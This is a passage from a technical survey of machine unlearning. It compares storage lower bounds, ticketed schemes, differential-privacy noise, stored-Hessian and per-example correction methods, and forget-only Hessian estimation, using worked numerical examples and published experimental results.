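Matrix completion fills in a matrix from partial measurements. This learner writes each row as a number times a vector. As its penalty shrinks to zero, it returns the matrix with the shortest rows that fit the measurements. In the example, each row has two measurements: its ten entries add up to 10, and one particular entry equals 1. A random permutation sets the column of that entry, so the column is different for every row. The shortest row that fits both measurements is all ones, whatever the column, so the output is always a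 matrix of ones.

Deleting a row's sum measurement reduces that row to a 1 in its chosen column and zeros elsewhere. The first target reveals which of the ten columns was chosen, the second reveals which of the remaining nine, and the last reveals nothing new. The total is log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, compared with 33.2 bits if the ten targets were counted separately.

### Other learners for the same task

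All four bounds apply to particular learners, and another learner for the same task may need less. In *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2023) describe a threshold learner that uses binary search. It tries the middle of the range first and stops if that threshold fits all the examples. If not, the mistakes show which half to search next. After a deletion, retraining would follow the same path and stop at the first threshold with no mistakes left. The learner can therefore store just the number of mistakes at each threshold on the path and subtract those due to the deleted examples.

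With 102,400 numbers, the path has at most 17 thresholds. Storing a count of up to 100 mistakes for each threshold takes 7 bits, or at most 119 bits in total. The final threshold, which determines the path, takes another 17 bits, so 136 bits are enough for any number of deletions. The leftmost-positive rule also fits the training data perfectly, but it needs at least 500 bits to support 50 deletions.

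Cherapanamjeri and colleagues look for storage bounds that hold for every learner. Their unlearner receives the deleted examples and whatever summary the learner stored, and they count the bits in that summary. This is forget-only unlearning if the summary counts as part of the model. They mostly study realizability testing, which means deciding whether any classifier in a given class fits all the remaining examples. Because there is only one right answer, their bounds don't depend on the learner.

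Thresholds show why supporting deletions can take a lot of storage. A threshold labels every number from its boundary upwards as positive, so it can't fit a positive example at or below a negative one. Suppose a dataset has a negative example at every number from 1 to 50 and positive examples at a secret selection of the same numbers. If the negatives from 2 to 50 are deleted, some threshold fits the remaining examples exactly when there is no positive at 1. If the negatives from 3 to 50 and any positive at 1 are deleted instead, some threshold fits exactly when there is no positive at 2. Repeating this test for all 50 numbers recovers the whole selection, so the stored summary must contain at least 50 bits. Binary search needs less storage because Ghazi and colleagues only require it to work on datasets that some threshold fits.

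The general bound uses the eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest sequence of labelled examples where, at every step, the class contains two classifiers that fit all the earlier examples but disagree on the next input. For thresholds on the numbers 1 to N, the dimension is N, because labelling the numbers positive from N down to 1 always leaves the next label undetermined. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the memory must be at least proportional to the smaller of the eluder dimension and the number of examples. This bound also covers approximate unlearning with ε up to 1 and any constant δ below one half, although Radić and colleagues describe the paper's results as mainly about exact unlearning.

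The VC dimension, the usual measure of how hard a class is to learn, doesn't predict how much memory is needed to support deletions. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it governs how many examples learning requires. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues construct classes with a constant VC dimension for which the memory must grow in proportion to the dataset.

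Limiting the number of deletions can greatly reduce the memory required. If no classifier fits a dataset, then none fits some small subset of it, and any single deletion that lets a classifier fit the remaining data must come from that subset. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, the subset has at most d + 2 examples, so storing those is enough for one deletion, however large the dataset is. For k deletions, the required memory grows roughly as d to the power k. In 100 dimensions, the lower bound is 4,949 bits for two deletions and over 75 million bits for five.

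### Notes kept by the data's owners

Ghazi and colleagues found a way to keep the information out of the central store. In a ticketed scheme, the learner gives each contributor a small note, called a ticket, for their example. A deletion request must include the tickets of the deleted examples. The unlearner has those tickets, the deleted examples and a small central summary, but no one else's tickets.

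For the leftmost-positive learner, each positive example's ticket can contain just the 17-bit position of the next positive example. If x₅₀, x₅₁ and x₅₂ are deleted, the ticket for x₅₂ gives x₅₃, the new threshold. The 500 bits are still stored, but they are spread over 50 tickets.

Duplicates complicate this, because the threshold moves only if every copy of an example is deleted. Writing the number of copies on each ticket would solve the problem, but Ghazi and colleagues found a way to use smaller tickets. Two copies get the tickets 1 and 1; three get 1, 2 and 2; and four get 2, 2, 2 and 2. If deletion requests return the tickets 2 and 2, other copies must remain, since a complete set of two would be 1 and 1. No complete set is contained in a larger one, so one bit per ticket is enough for up to four copies. Beyond that, ticket size grows extraordinarily slowly with the number of copies,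 but Ghazi and colleagues prove that the tickets and the central summary can't both stay below a fixed size.

A more general scheme works for any class whose datasets have short summaries that can be merged. It arranges the examples as the leaves of a binary tree. With eight examples, the ticket for example 5 contains one summary of examples 1 to 4, one of example 6, and one of examples 7 and 8. Merging these gives a summary of everything except example 5. For thresholds, the summary needs only the largest negative and the smallest positive example. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues use this approach for realizability testing and store only one bit centrally, with tickets that grow with the logarithm of the number of examples. Without tickets, threshold testing requires memory proportional to the size of the dataset. For some classes, however, tickets must be almost as large as the dataset.

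The learner has to issue tickets during training, so they are no help to someone who receives a finished model without them.

### Can neural networks use what they memorize?

Large neural networks already store a lot about their training data, and Ghazi and colleagues cite attacks that extract training text and images from generative models. Radić and colleagues leave open whether an unlearner could use this memorized information to provide a certificate. Their bound gives an amount of information but doesn't identify which information is needed. In the threshold example, a model that memorized all 49 negative examples would store 490 extra bits, and none of them would help find the next positive. Likewise, extracting some training examples from a network falls far short of recovering whatever determines the retrained model for every possible deletion request.

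The discrete form of the bound also gives little information about networks trained in the usual way. For a randomized learner, the formula for β adds to η the probability that two retraining runs on the same data produce different models. With random starting parameters and shuffled data, that probability is practically 1, so the penalty cancels the entropy. Fixing the random choices in advance would avoid this, but someone would still have to find deletion requests for which the retrained networks provably carry a lot of new information.

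If a model did store enough to support later deletions, privacy would suffer. Suppose someone publishes the threshold model with its 500 extra bits and an exact unlearner. Anyone can read x₅₀ from the model and run the unlearner to delete it, which returns x₅₁. Deleting both from the original model returns x₅₂. After 50 requests, someone who never saw the data knows the exact position of every positive example. The owner can't prevent this by keeping the dataset private, because a forget-only unlearner doesn't need it.

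Tickets keep this information out of the model, but in the threshold scheme each ticket contains another person's data. Ghazi and colleagues propose encrypting tickets, which would be essential here. If an organisation deleted its training data because of retention rules, keeping a model that can reproduce the data may break the same rules.

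## What can be guaranteed by preparing before the deletion request?

A developer who expects deletion requests can prepare during training in two ways. The first is to use a learning algorithm whose output depends little on any small group of examples, so that a little random noise hides the difference between the trained model and one retrained without the deleted data. The second is to store extra information for the unlearning algorithm. Adding noise requires almost no storage but makes the model less accurate, often more so as the number of parameters grows. Stored information can reduce the noise needed, but it takes up space and may reveal something about the data.

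### A private model has already unlearned

A learner A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ by the presence of one record, and for every set E of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ

Suppose an unlearner responds to a deletion request by returning the model unchanged. If S′ is S without the deleted record, the left side of the inequality describes the unlearned model and the right side describes the retrained one. The inequality is then the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning, so a private model satisfies this definition for any single deletion without an update.

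Group privacy extends this to m deletions. We remove the records in U from S one at a time and apply the inequality at each step. After m steps, ε becomes mε and δ grows by a factor of (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With ε = 0.1 and ten deletions, the guarantee weakens to ε = 1, with a δ about 16 times larger.

Heinzler and colleagues point out that a private model also protects against attackers who compare the model before and after a deletion, because there is only one version. Adding noise only when a request arrives, as the definition by Sekhari and colleagues allows, removes this protection.

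### How far a deletion can move the model

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity, which here is the largest distance that removing m examples can move the model. We can bound it for a learner that minimizes

F(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w, z) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

The sum runs over the n training examples z. The loss f is convex in w (it never curves downwards), and its gradient has length at most L. The second term is a regularizer, a penalty on large parameters. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, meets these conditions with L = 1 if every input has length at most 1.

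Let ŵ be the trained model and w′ the retraining target.

1. At ŵ, the gradient of F is zero, so λŵ exactly cancels the average of the n loss gradients. None of these is longer than L, so ‖λŵ‖ ≤ L.
2. Assign each example an equal share of the penalty. At ŵ the forget examples and the retained examples then pull with equal and opposite force. Each forget example contributes at most L from its loss and at most L from its share of the penalty, so the total force is at most 2mL. Averaged over the n − m retained examples, the gradient of the retained objective at ŵ is at most 2mL/(n − m).
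3. The penalty gives the retained objective a curvature of at least λ in every direction. Its gradient therefore grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from its minimum, w′.

Dividing the largest possible force by the smallest possible stiffness gives

‖ŵ − w′‖ ≤ 2mL/(λ(n − m))

With L = 1, λ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and m = 10, the model moves by at most about 0.20. A standard result, which Heinzler and colleagues also use, gives the noise that hides a shift of this size for ε up to 1. It is Gaussian noise on every parameter with standard deviation

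σ = (largest shift) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 0.97. The same noise keeps the Rényi divergence below about 0.021α.

This unlearner needs only L, λ, m and the size of the dataset, all of which a developer can publish with the model. It doesn't need the forget data or stored statistics about individual examples. Someone who downloads the model could therefore issue a certificate in the forget-only setting, provided the model minimizes F. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, because their losses aren't convex.

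Reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises σ from 0.97 to 97, but increasing λ pulls all the parameters towards zero and can make the model fit the data poorly.

### What the noise does to accuracy

The noise vector has a typical length of σ√d, where d is the number of parameters, which is about 9.7 for 100 parameters and 97 for 10,000. By the first step of the derivation, the trained model has a length of at most L/λ = 100, so with 10,000 parameters the noise can be as large as the model.

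How much the noise reduces accuracy depends on the loss. In the logistic regression example, inputs have length at most 1, so the noise changes any one input's score by an amount with a standard deviation of at most 0.97, whatever the dimension d. Other losses can be affected by errors in all the parameters at once, and in those cases the reduction in accuracy grows with d.

The noise therefore also limits an unlearner's deletion capacity. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* determines the capacity of methods based on differential privacy up to a constant factor. For convex losses it is

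nεt/√(d log(1/δ))

where t is the permitted excess loss. For strongly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive value, √t replaces t. In both cases, going from 100 parameters to a million reduces the number of possible deletions by a factor of 100.

Deletion requests also tend to arrive over time. A private model's guarantee covers a fixed total number of deletions, so a model prepared for ten is not certified for an eleventh at the same ε. The same paper shows that unlearners that update the model face a similar limit. If such an unlearner doesn't change the model when a request is empty and stores no extra information, the guarantees for k separate requests, each with parameter ε, add up to at most kε.

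### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

In the logistic regression example, if two datasets produce the same trained model, their retraining targets are at most 0.40 apart, because both lie within 0.20 of that model. The proof by Radić and colleagues needs an unlearner that, when the request is empty, usually moves a model by less than half the distance between the targets, here at most 0.20. Noise with σ = 0.97 moves even a one-parameter model by more than 0.20 about 84% of the time. With u at 84%, both of the lower bounds on ε for two datasets are negative, so they don't exclude any value of ε.

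The certificate is valid, but the added noise makes the model less useful. No fixed amount of noise can certify the hard-margin support vector machine in this way. On separable data it is the limit of a regularized learner as λ shrinks to zero, and the bound on how far a deletion can move the model grows without limit as λ shrinks.

### Storing the curvature

Sekhari and colleagues reduce the noise by storing the Hessian of the full training loss at the trained model. In the one-number model, this is the total stiffness. When a request arrives, the unlearner subtracts the forget examples' Hessians to get the Hessian of the retained loss. It then uses a Newton update to move the model towards the estimated retraining target, and adds noise to cover the remaining error.

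That error is at most 2ML²m²/(λ³n²), where M bounds how fast the Hessian changes with the parameters. Squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, so M is zero and the update gives the retraining target exactly. For other losses, the error shrinks with the square of m/n, whereas an unchanged model's distance from the target shrinks only in proportion to m/n. The smaller error requires less noise, so deletion capacity becomes at least proportional to n/d^(1/4). Going from 100 parameters to a million divides the guaranteed capacity by 10, compared with 100 under differential privacy.

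Small datasets may not benefit, because the Newton bound depends on λ cubed. In the logistic regression example, M is about 0.1, and L rises to 2 because it now includes the penalty. The Newton bound is then 0.77, which is worse than the 0.20 for leaving the model alone. With a million examples, the Newton bound falls to 0.00008, compared with 0.002 for leaving the model alone.

The Hessian's size doesn't depend on the number of examples, but for a model with d parameters it contains d² numbers. That is 100 million for a model with 10,000 parameters and a billion billion for one with a billion.

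Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems, even an unlearner that stores all the retained data can delete only a certain fraction of the examples before the model becomes too inaccurate. Suppose a learner estimates the average of fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, with squared loss. The best estimate is 0.5. If people withdraw a sixth of the data and every withdrawn flip is a 1, the average of the rest falls to 0.4. Estimating 0.4 instead of 0.5 raises the expected loss by 0.01, the most that Sekhari and colleagues allow. Perfect unlearning can't prevent this, because retraining on the remaining flips also gives 0.4.

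### One stored vector per example

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, compute and store a correction vector for each training example in advance. They compare the training run with one that starts from the same parameters and uses the same batches, but without example u. When a batch contains u, leaving it out shifts the parameters by η/b times the gradient for u, where η is the step size and b is the batch size. Each later step multiplies the accumulated shift by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian for that batch. The total shift at the end of the run is the correction for u, and adding it to the trained parameters gives approximately the model trained without u. To delete several examples, the unlearner adds their corrections.

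We can try this on the one-number model, with all examples in one batch and many small steps of equal size. The stored correction approaches −1 for set A and −0.4 for set B, so the corrected models are 0 and 0.6, while retraining gives −1 and 0.5. The correction differs between the two sets, so it contains information about the retained data that the trained model lacks. It is too small in both cases because H still includes the forget example's own stiffness. This error matters much less when the forget example is one of thousands.

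Qiao and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, by deleting 20% of the training examples one at a time. Adding the vectors took milliseconds. After the deletions, a logistic regression model had 87.5% accuracy, 0.25 percentage points below retraining. A small neural network with 21,840 parameters had 91.5% accuracy, 2.25 points below retraining, while the stored-Hessian method was 10.25 points below.

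The certificate for the neural network uses ε = 100 and δ = 0.1. An ε of 100 allows a property to be more than 10⁴³ times as likely in unlearned models as in retrained ones, so the certificate guarantees practically nothing. The logistic regression certificate, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, is much more meaningful.

Qiao and colleagues derive an error bound for the method that shrinks exponentially with the number of training steps, assuming step sizes that decrease geometrically. The bound can't hold for steps of constant size, since the error of 0.1 for set B remains however long training continues. For non-convex losses, Qiao and colleagues write that they know of no popular problem that meets all their conditions. Without a reliable bound, the unlearner can't tell how much noise to add.

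For n examples and d parameters, the method stores n × d numbers, and the time to compute them grows with n²d. A million examples and a billion parameters would require storing a million billion numbers. If users always withdraw all their data together, keeping a single vector per user saves space. Qiao and colleagues also note that the vectors may create additional privacy risks. They suggest that users keep their own vectors and return them with a deletion request, as with the tickets of Ghazi and colleagues.

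### Noise fitted to the retained data

Differential privacy has to hide which dataset the developer used, so its noise must cover the largest change possible on any dataset. Heinzler and colleagues observe that unlearning requires less. An unlearning certificate compares two models for the same retained data R, and the noise can therefore depend on R. They define retain sensitivity as

RS(R) = max ‖g(R ∪ Z) − g(R)‖

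where the maximum is over all sets Z of at most m added examples, and g gives the model before any noise, including the unlearner's update if there is one. Gaussian noise scaled to RS(R) gives the same (ε, δ) certificate as noise scaled to the worst case over all datasets.

For the regularized learner, this replaces λ with λ_R, the smallest curvature of the retained objective, which includes curvature from the data as well as the penalty. If λ is 0.01 and the data add 0.04 in every direction, then λ_R is 0.05 and σ falls from 0.97 to 0.19. The error bound for the Newton update has the cube of λ in its denominator, so it falls by a factor of 125.

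Using retain sensitivity reduces the noise most when λ is small, which is often the setting that gives the best accuracy. Heinzler and colleagues tested this on MNIST images reduced to between 15 and 50 dimensions. At small λ, noise based on the worst case left the classifiers close to random guessing, while noise based on retain sensitivity allowed accuracy close to that of retraining under the same certificate. This result depended partly on reducing the dimension. If a linear model has more parameters than examples, the data add no curvature in some directions, so λ_R equals λ and the noise is not reduced.

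Retain sensitivity can also be finite when the worst-case sensitivity over all datasets is infinite. For example, if the regularized learner's penalty is set to zero, its worst-case bound is infinite, but the retained data may still provide enough curvature for a certificate.

Heinzler and colleagues assume access to all the retained data and leave open how much information is necessary, but their formulas use only a few statistics, such as λ_R. With squared loss, the Hessian that Sekhari and colleagues store would be enough, because subtracting the forget examples' contribution gives the retained curvature exactly. Someone with only the model and the forget data can't compute λ_R and has to use λ instead.

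Under this certificate, the noise can't be scaled to how much the particular forget set matters, because the certificate compares the result with a retrained model after an empty request, and the noise on that model can't depend on examples it never saw. Suppose an unlearner uses σ = 0.097 for a forget example with little influence and σ = 0.97 for empty requests. Even if both one-parameter models have the same centre, the retrained model lands more than 0.5 from it about 61% of the time, and the unlearned one less than once in a million. Covering that difference takes an ε of more than 14. Heinzler and colleagues mention concurrent work that does fit the noise to the forget set, but its guarantee uses a different comparison, in which the reference procedure also depends on the forget set.

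Noise that depends on the retained data may reveal information about those data. Heinzler and colleagues point out that certified unlearning doesn't by itself protect the people whose records remain.

### Typical and unusual forget data

*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* considers an in-distribution case, where the training data come from the same distribution as future test data and an adversary chooses which training data to delete. The unlearner starts from the trained model, runs gradient descent on the retained data until the model is close to the minimum of the loss on those data, and adds noise.

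For strongly convex losses, this method can delete a number of examples proportional to n√t, regardless of the number of parameters. No method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. The table compares this method with the methods that don't need retained data, for a fixed ε and a fixed loss limit.

| Method | What the unlearner uses | Extra storage | Deletion capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
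| Differential privacy | Model | None | Proportional to n/√d |
| Stored Hessian | Model, forget data and Hessian | d² numbers | At least proportional to n/d^(1/4) |
| Gradient descent after the request | Model and retained data | The retained data | Proportional to n |

In a linear regression experiment with 20 deletions from 10,000 examples, the error of a model trained with differential privacy grew almost linearly with the number of dimensions. Since linear regression uses squared loss, a stored Hessian would have allowed exact unlearning without the retained data.

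In the out-of-distribution case, the forget data can be anything, including corrupted or malicious records. One such record can make unlearning slower than retraining. Suppose 999 retained values average 0 and the forget value is 1,000,000. Training on all 1,000 values gives an average of 1,000, so gradient descent starts farther from the retained average than it would from a fresh start near 0.

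A limit L on the length of each example's gradient prevents this. With that limit, the bound of 2mL/(λ(n − m)) holds for any forget data, but ordinary squared loss has no such limit. The paper therefore changes training so that, at every step and separately for each parameter, the learner discards the largest and smallest gradient values and averages the rest. In the example, the learner discards the extreme value's gradient, so the trained model stays close to 0.

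The guarantee covers forget sets of up to a third of the data, or less if the curvature of the loss varies widely between directions. In experiments with 1,000 examples, some with shifted labels, unlearning could take ten times as long after ordinary training as after robust training. The developer has to decide how many values to discard before knowing how many deletions will follow.

Robust training leaves the model near the minimum of the retained loss before any request arrives. A forget-only unlearner could in principle add noise to this model without further training. But the model's distance from that minimum depends on how well a single model can fit all the retained examples, so the developer would have to publish a bound on that distance with the model.

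## Can the missing information about retained data be estimated?

Someone who receives a finished model usually gets no stored Hessian, tickets or correction vectors with it, but may still be able to estimate the missing information about the retained data. For learners that minimize a smooth convex loss, the model and the forget data determine the gradient of the retained loss, and only the curvature of that loss is missing. Two methods from 2025 try to estimate the curvature, one from the forget data and the other from surrogate data.

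### The retained gradient comes from the forget data

Let ŵ be the trained model, and let g_f and g_r be the gradients at ŵ of the total loss on the forget data and on the retained data. If training reached an exact minimum, the two add up to zero, so

g_r = −g_f

This is the balance of forces from the one-number model. To estimate where retraining would end, we approximate the retained loss near ŵ by a quadratic. If the model moves by v, the retained gradient changes from g_r to about g_r + H_r v, where H_r is the Hessian of the retained loss. Retraining ends where this gradient is zero. Solving for v gives the Newton update:

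w_new = ŵ − H_r⁻¹g_r = ŵ + H_r⁻¹g_f

In the one-number model, g_f is 1 × (1 − 3) = −2, so the update gives 1 − 2/H, which is −1 for set A (H = 1) and 0.5 for set B (H = 4). Both match retraining exactly because the loss is quadratic. In the ridge regression example of Radić and colleagues, g_f is also the same for every dataset (−1), and only the retained curvature differs (2, 4 or 6).

The identity fails if training stops early. Suppose the data include set A and training stops at 1.1 instead of 1. The forget gradient is then −1.9 and the retained gradient is 2.1. An unlearner that assumes the retained gradient is 1.9 ends at −0.8 instead of −1, and it can't detect the error because measuring the total gradient requires all the data. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, point out that this error also affects certificates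 for Newton updates, which may become vacuous for models far from convergence.

Even without an estimate of the Hessian, limits on the curvature narrow down the answer. Suppose we know that the retained loss has a curvature of at least α and at most β in every direction. The retraining target must then lie in a ball whose diameter runs from ŵ + g_f/β to ŵ + g_f/α. This holds for losses that aren't quadratic too, because the average curvature between ŵ and the target obeys the same limits. An unlearner that moves to the centre of the ball is therefore off by at most

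(1/α − 1/β)‖g_f‖/2

With α = 1 and β = 4, the midpoint for the one-number model is again −0.25 and the largest possible error is again 0.75. A certificate based on an estimated Hessian should improve on this bound.

### Estimating the Hessian from the forget data

Ahmed and colleagues estimate H_r from the trained model and the forget data alone. If we could measure the retained loss at many points near ŵ, this would be easy. A small move v changes that loss by about

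g_r·v + ½ vᵀH_r v

We know g_r, so every measurement would give one equation for H_r. In the forget-only setting nobody can take these measurements, so Ahmed and colleagues use changes in the forget loss instead:

1. Draw several hundred random moves v from a Gaussian distribution.
2. For each move, compute the change in the forget loss, Δ_f(v).
3. Find the matrix X that minimizes the average of (½ vᵀXv − g_f·v − Δ_f(v))², allowing only matrices with no downward curvature. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve.
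4. Use X in place of H_r in the Newton update, and add noise.

Both losses change very little when v is small, and the argument for substituting the change in forget loss for the change in retained loss is that two such small changes must be close to each other. But the part that depends on the curvature is much smaller than either change. Moving w from 1 to 1.01 changes the forget loss by −0.01995 and the retained loss by 0.02005 with set A or 0.0202 with set B. The substitution is therefore off by about 0.04, more than 250 times the difference of 0.00015 between A and B. The signs are opposite because, by the gradient identity, any move that raises the forget loss lowers the retained loss by the same amount to first order.

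Averaging over many random moves removes most of this error, because the first-order errors for v and −v cancel. The curvature of the forget loss remains, so X approaches the Hessian of the forget data. In the one-number model, X approaches 1 for both sets and the update returns −1, which is correct for set A but off by 1.5 for set B. Leaving the model unchanged would give an error of only 0.5 for set B.

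The method thus relies on the forget data having the same curvature as the retained data. It also needs a scale factor, because the identity g_r = −g_f holds for total losses. If the forget set is a random 10% of the data, the total retained curvature is about nine times the total forget curvature. Without this factor, which the published formulas don't include, the update would be about nine times too long.

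Checking the main assumption requires the retained loss, which is unavailable in the forget-only setting. Sets A and B also give the estimator identical inputs, so any estimator returns the same answer for both. The problem is worse for small requests. For a linear classifier with squared loss, the loss on a single example has curvature in only one direction and provides no information about the others.

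One of Ahmed and colleagues' two theoretical guarantees assumes that the changes in the retained and forget losses never differ by more than ε. They conclude that the error in the estimated Hessian, measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most 2ε√d/(d + 2) for d parameters. This would make the method more accurate in high dimensions. However, the proof treats the difference as the same for every move v. If the difference is instead +ε when the first coordinate of v is larger in size than the second, and −ε otherwise, the estimated Hessian is off by about 0.9ε, however many parameters there are. With 512 parameters, the stated bound is only 0.09ε.

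Their other guarantee bounds the size of the retained gradient after the update in proportion to how fast the Hessian changes, but it leaves out the direct effect of using the wrong Hessian. With squared loss the Hessian never changes, so the bound is zero however wrong the estimate is. In the one-number model with set B, the update to −1 changes the retained gradient from 2 to −6. Without a valid bound on its error, the method is a heuristic whose value depends on how it performs in experiments.

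### How well the estimate works

For their main experiments, Ahmed and colleagues used ResNet-18, an existing neural network, to compute image features and trained a linear classifier on those features with squared loss. They then deleted a random 10% of the training images. The table gives test accuracy for four standard image datasets.

| Dataset | Retrained | Update with true Hessian | Update with estimated Hessian |
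|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 70.3% | 70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.0% | 49.8% | 51.6% |
| StanfordDogs | 59.3% | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| Caltech-256 | 54.4% | 47.6% | 49.4% |

The update with the estimated Hessian gave results within 1.8 percentage points of the update with the true one. But the update with the true Hessian was up to 6.8 points less accurate than retraining. With squared loss, that update should match retraining exactly, apart from any added noise, so something other than the missing Hessian must have reduced accuracy.

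These numbers provide little evidence of forgetting. Ahmed and colleagues compare their method with retraining and with the true-Hessian update, but not with the original model. On CIFAR-10, the retrained classifier labelled 74% of the retained images and 72% of the deleted images correctly, so training on an image made little difference to accuracy. The original model would probably have had similar scores.

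The method also did worse on larger deletion requests. When Ahmed and colleagues deleted 5% of CIFAR-10, accuracy matched retraining to the nearest percentage point. At 15%, test accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 73% for retraining. Test accuracy rose from 57% with 250 random moves to 70% with 500 and 72% with 1,000. ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image, so the Hessian has 131,328 distinct entries, which even 1,000 equations alone can't determine.

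Four other methods that use no retained images reached between 20.6% and 52.1% test accuracy on the same CIFAR-10 task, compared with 70% for the estimated Hessian. Ahmed and colleagues also applied their method to a neural network whose last few layers they had replaced with a linear approximation. After they deleted 20% of CIFAR-100, the network's test accuracy was 60%, close to the retrained network's 62.2%. The two networks differed more on the retained images, where the first scored 70% and the retrained one 65.7%.

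These experiments used only randomly chosen forget sets. That is the most favourable case, because thousands of random images have nearly the same average curvature as the rest. The experiments don't test requests to delete a whole class, one person's photographs or a single image.

### Using surrogate data instead

Basaran and colleagues, a team that overlaps with the previous one, compute the Hessian from surrogate data. Let H_s be the average Hessian of the surrogate examples, and let H_u and ḡ be the average Hessian and average gradient of the m forget examples. For a training set of n examples, they estimate the average retained Hessian as

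Ĥ = (nH_s − mH_u)/(n − m)

and update the model to

ŵ + (m/(n − m)) Ĥ⁻¹ḡ

The factor m/(n − m) converts the forget gradient into an average over the retained examples. In the one-number model with two training examples, a surrogate with an average stiffness of 2 gives a retained stiffness of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. If the surrogate's average stiffness is below 0.5, the estimated retained stiffness is negative and the model moves in the wrong direction. The proof avoids this by limiting the curvature and the size of the request.

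The formula subtracts the forget examples' curvature, so the surrogate data only need to resemble the original training set, and the forget data can be unusual. By contrast, Ahmed and colleagues in effect use the forget data as the surrogate.

The error bound requires every example's loss to have a curvature between α and β, a gradient no longer than L and a Hessian that changes at a rate of at most γ. It measures the distance between the training and surrogate distributions by total variation (TV), the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The average Hessians of the two distributions then differ by at most 2β·TV. With n₁ training examples and n₂ surrogate examples, the updated model's distance from the retraining target is at most

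Δ = 2γLm²/(α³n₁²) + ‖ḡ‖ × [m(n₁ − n₂)β + 2mn₂β·TV] / [(n₁α − mβ)(n₂α − mβ)]

The part before the plus sign bounds the error of a Newton update with the true Hessian, as in the stored-Hessian method. The rest bounds the additional error from the surrogate. The derivation assumes that both datasets are large enough for sampling error to be negligible. Basaran and colleagues then add Gaussian noise, computing its standard deviation with the same formula as before, with Δ as the largest shift.

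When n₁ = n₂ = 10,000, m = 100, α = 0.1, β = γ = L = 1 and the forget gradient has length 0.1, the bound is 0.20 + 0.247 × TV. That is 0.20 for a perfect surrogate (TV = 0) and 0.45 at the maximum TV of 1. Halving the size of the surrogate set raises the bound to 0.34 even if TV is 0.

The bound stays finite even for a surrogate unrelated to the training data, because the limits on curvature already restrict where the retraining target can be. Those limits give a much better bound without any surrogate. The average gradient over the retained examples at ŵ has length (100/9,900) × 0.1, or about 0.00101. Dividing by α shows that the target is at most 0.0101 from the trained model, so the guaranteed error bound is 20 times smaller for leaving the model unchanged than for updating it with a perfect surrogate. Moving to the centre of the ball of possible targets reduces the largest possible error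 to 0.0045.

With far more training examples, the 0.20 shrinks faster than the other terms. Even then, with these values of α and β, the surrogate bound is better than the ball's only if TV is below about 0.02. The surrogate doesn't improve the certificate in this example, but it can still improve the model, because the actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

### Estimating the distance from the model

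Basaran and colleagues propose a way to estimate TV from the model and the surrogate data. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' likelihoods, because TV is at most √(1 − e^(−KL)). They estimate KL in four steps:

1. Train a second classifier on the surrogate data.
2. Compare the two classifiers' predicted probabilities on the surrogate data, to estimate how the relation between inputs and labels differs.
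3. Treat the original classifier as a model of its training inputs, in which inputs with high raw class scores are more likely. Generate samples from that model by a random walk.
4. Train another network to tell these samples from the surrogate inputs, and compute the divergence between the input distributions from its outputs.

Adding the same number to all of an input's class scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged but changes the likelihood that step 3 assigns to the input. Ordinary classifier training therefore doesn't determine the input distribution that this step uses. In step 4, the true divergence is the maximum over all possible functions, so a network that falls short of the best function underestimates it, apart from sampling error. A certificate needs an upper bound, because underestimating the distance means adding too little noise. As with the Hessian, two training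 sets that produce the same model get the same estimate, even if one is much further from the surrogate.

In an appendix, Basaran and colleagues check the resulting estimates of Δ. On synthetic data, where they could compute the divergence exactly, the average estimates ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 and the exact values from 0.23 to 0.41. For StanfordDogs, the estimates were 0.51, 0.41 and 0.31, compared with reference values of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.25, which were themselves estimated with access to the training data. The agreement is fairly good, but the average estimate was too low in three of the eight settings. The limit on TV also levels off near 1, so large errors in KL may hardly affect Δ when the datasets are far apart.

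### What the surrogate experiments tested

In experiments on real images, Basaran and colleagues split each dataset into a training part and a surrogate part with different class proportions. They trained linear classifiers on ResNet-18 features and deleted 10% of the training part. The table shows accuracy on test images and on deleted images for the most uneven split they report.

| Dataset | Images | Retrained | Update with true Hessian | Update with surrogate |
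|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Test | 76.2% | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deleted | 76.0% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| StanfordDogs | Test | 73.7% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| StanfordDogs | Deleted | 75.2% | 73.2% | 73.1% |
| Caltech256 | Test | 72.0% | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| Caltech256 | Deleted | 72.2% | 71.2% | 74.6% |

Replacing the true Hessian with a surrogate barely reduced test accuracy. Basaran and colleagues also ran membership inference, an attempt to tell whether an example was in the training data. On the models updated with a surrogate, its accuracy was between 48.8% and 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

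Repeated runs on StanfordDogs provide better evidence of forgetting, because they include the original model. With the most even division, the original classifier labelled 83.6% of the deleted images correctly, the retrained one 71.1% and the one updated with surrogate data 72.0%. The update therefore removed nearly all of the accuracy gained by training on those images. After the update, accuracy on the retained images was 85.0%, compared with 84.2% after retraining.

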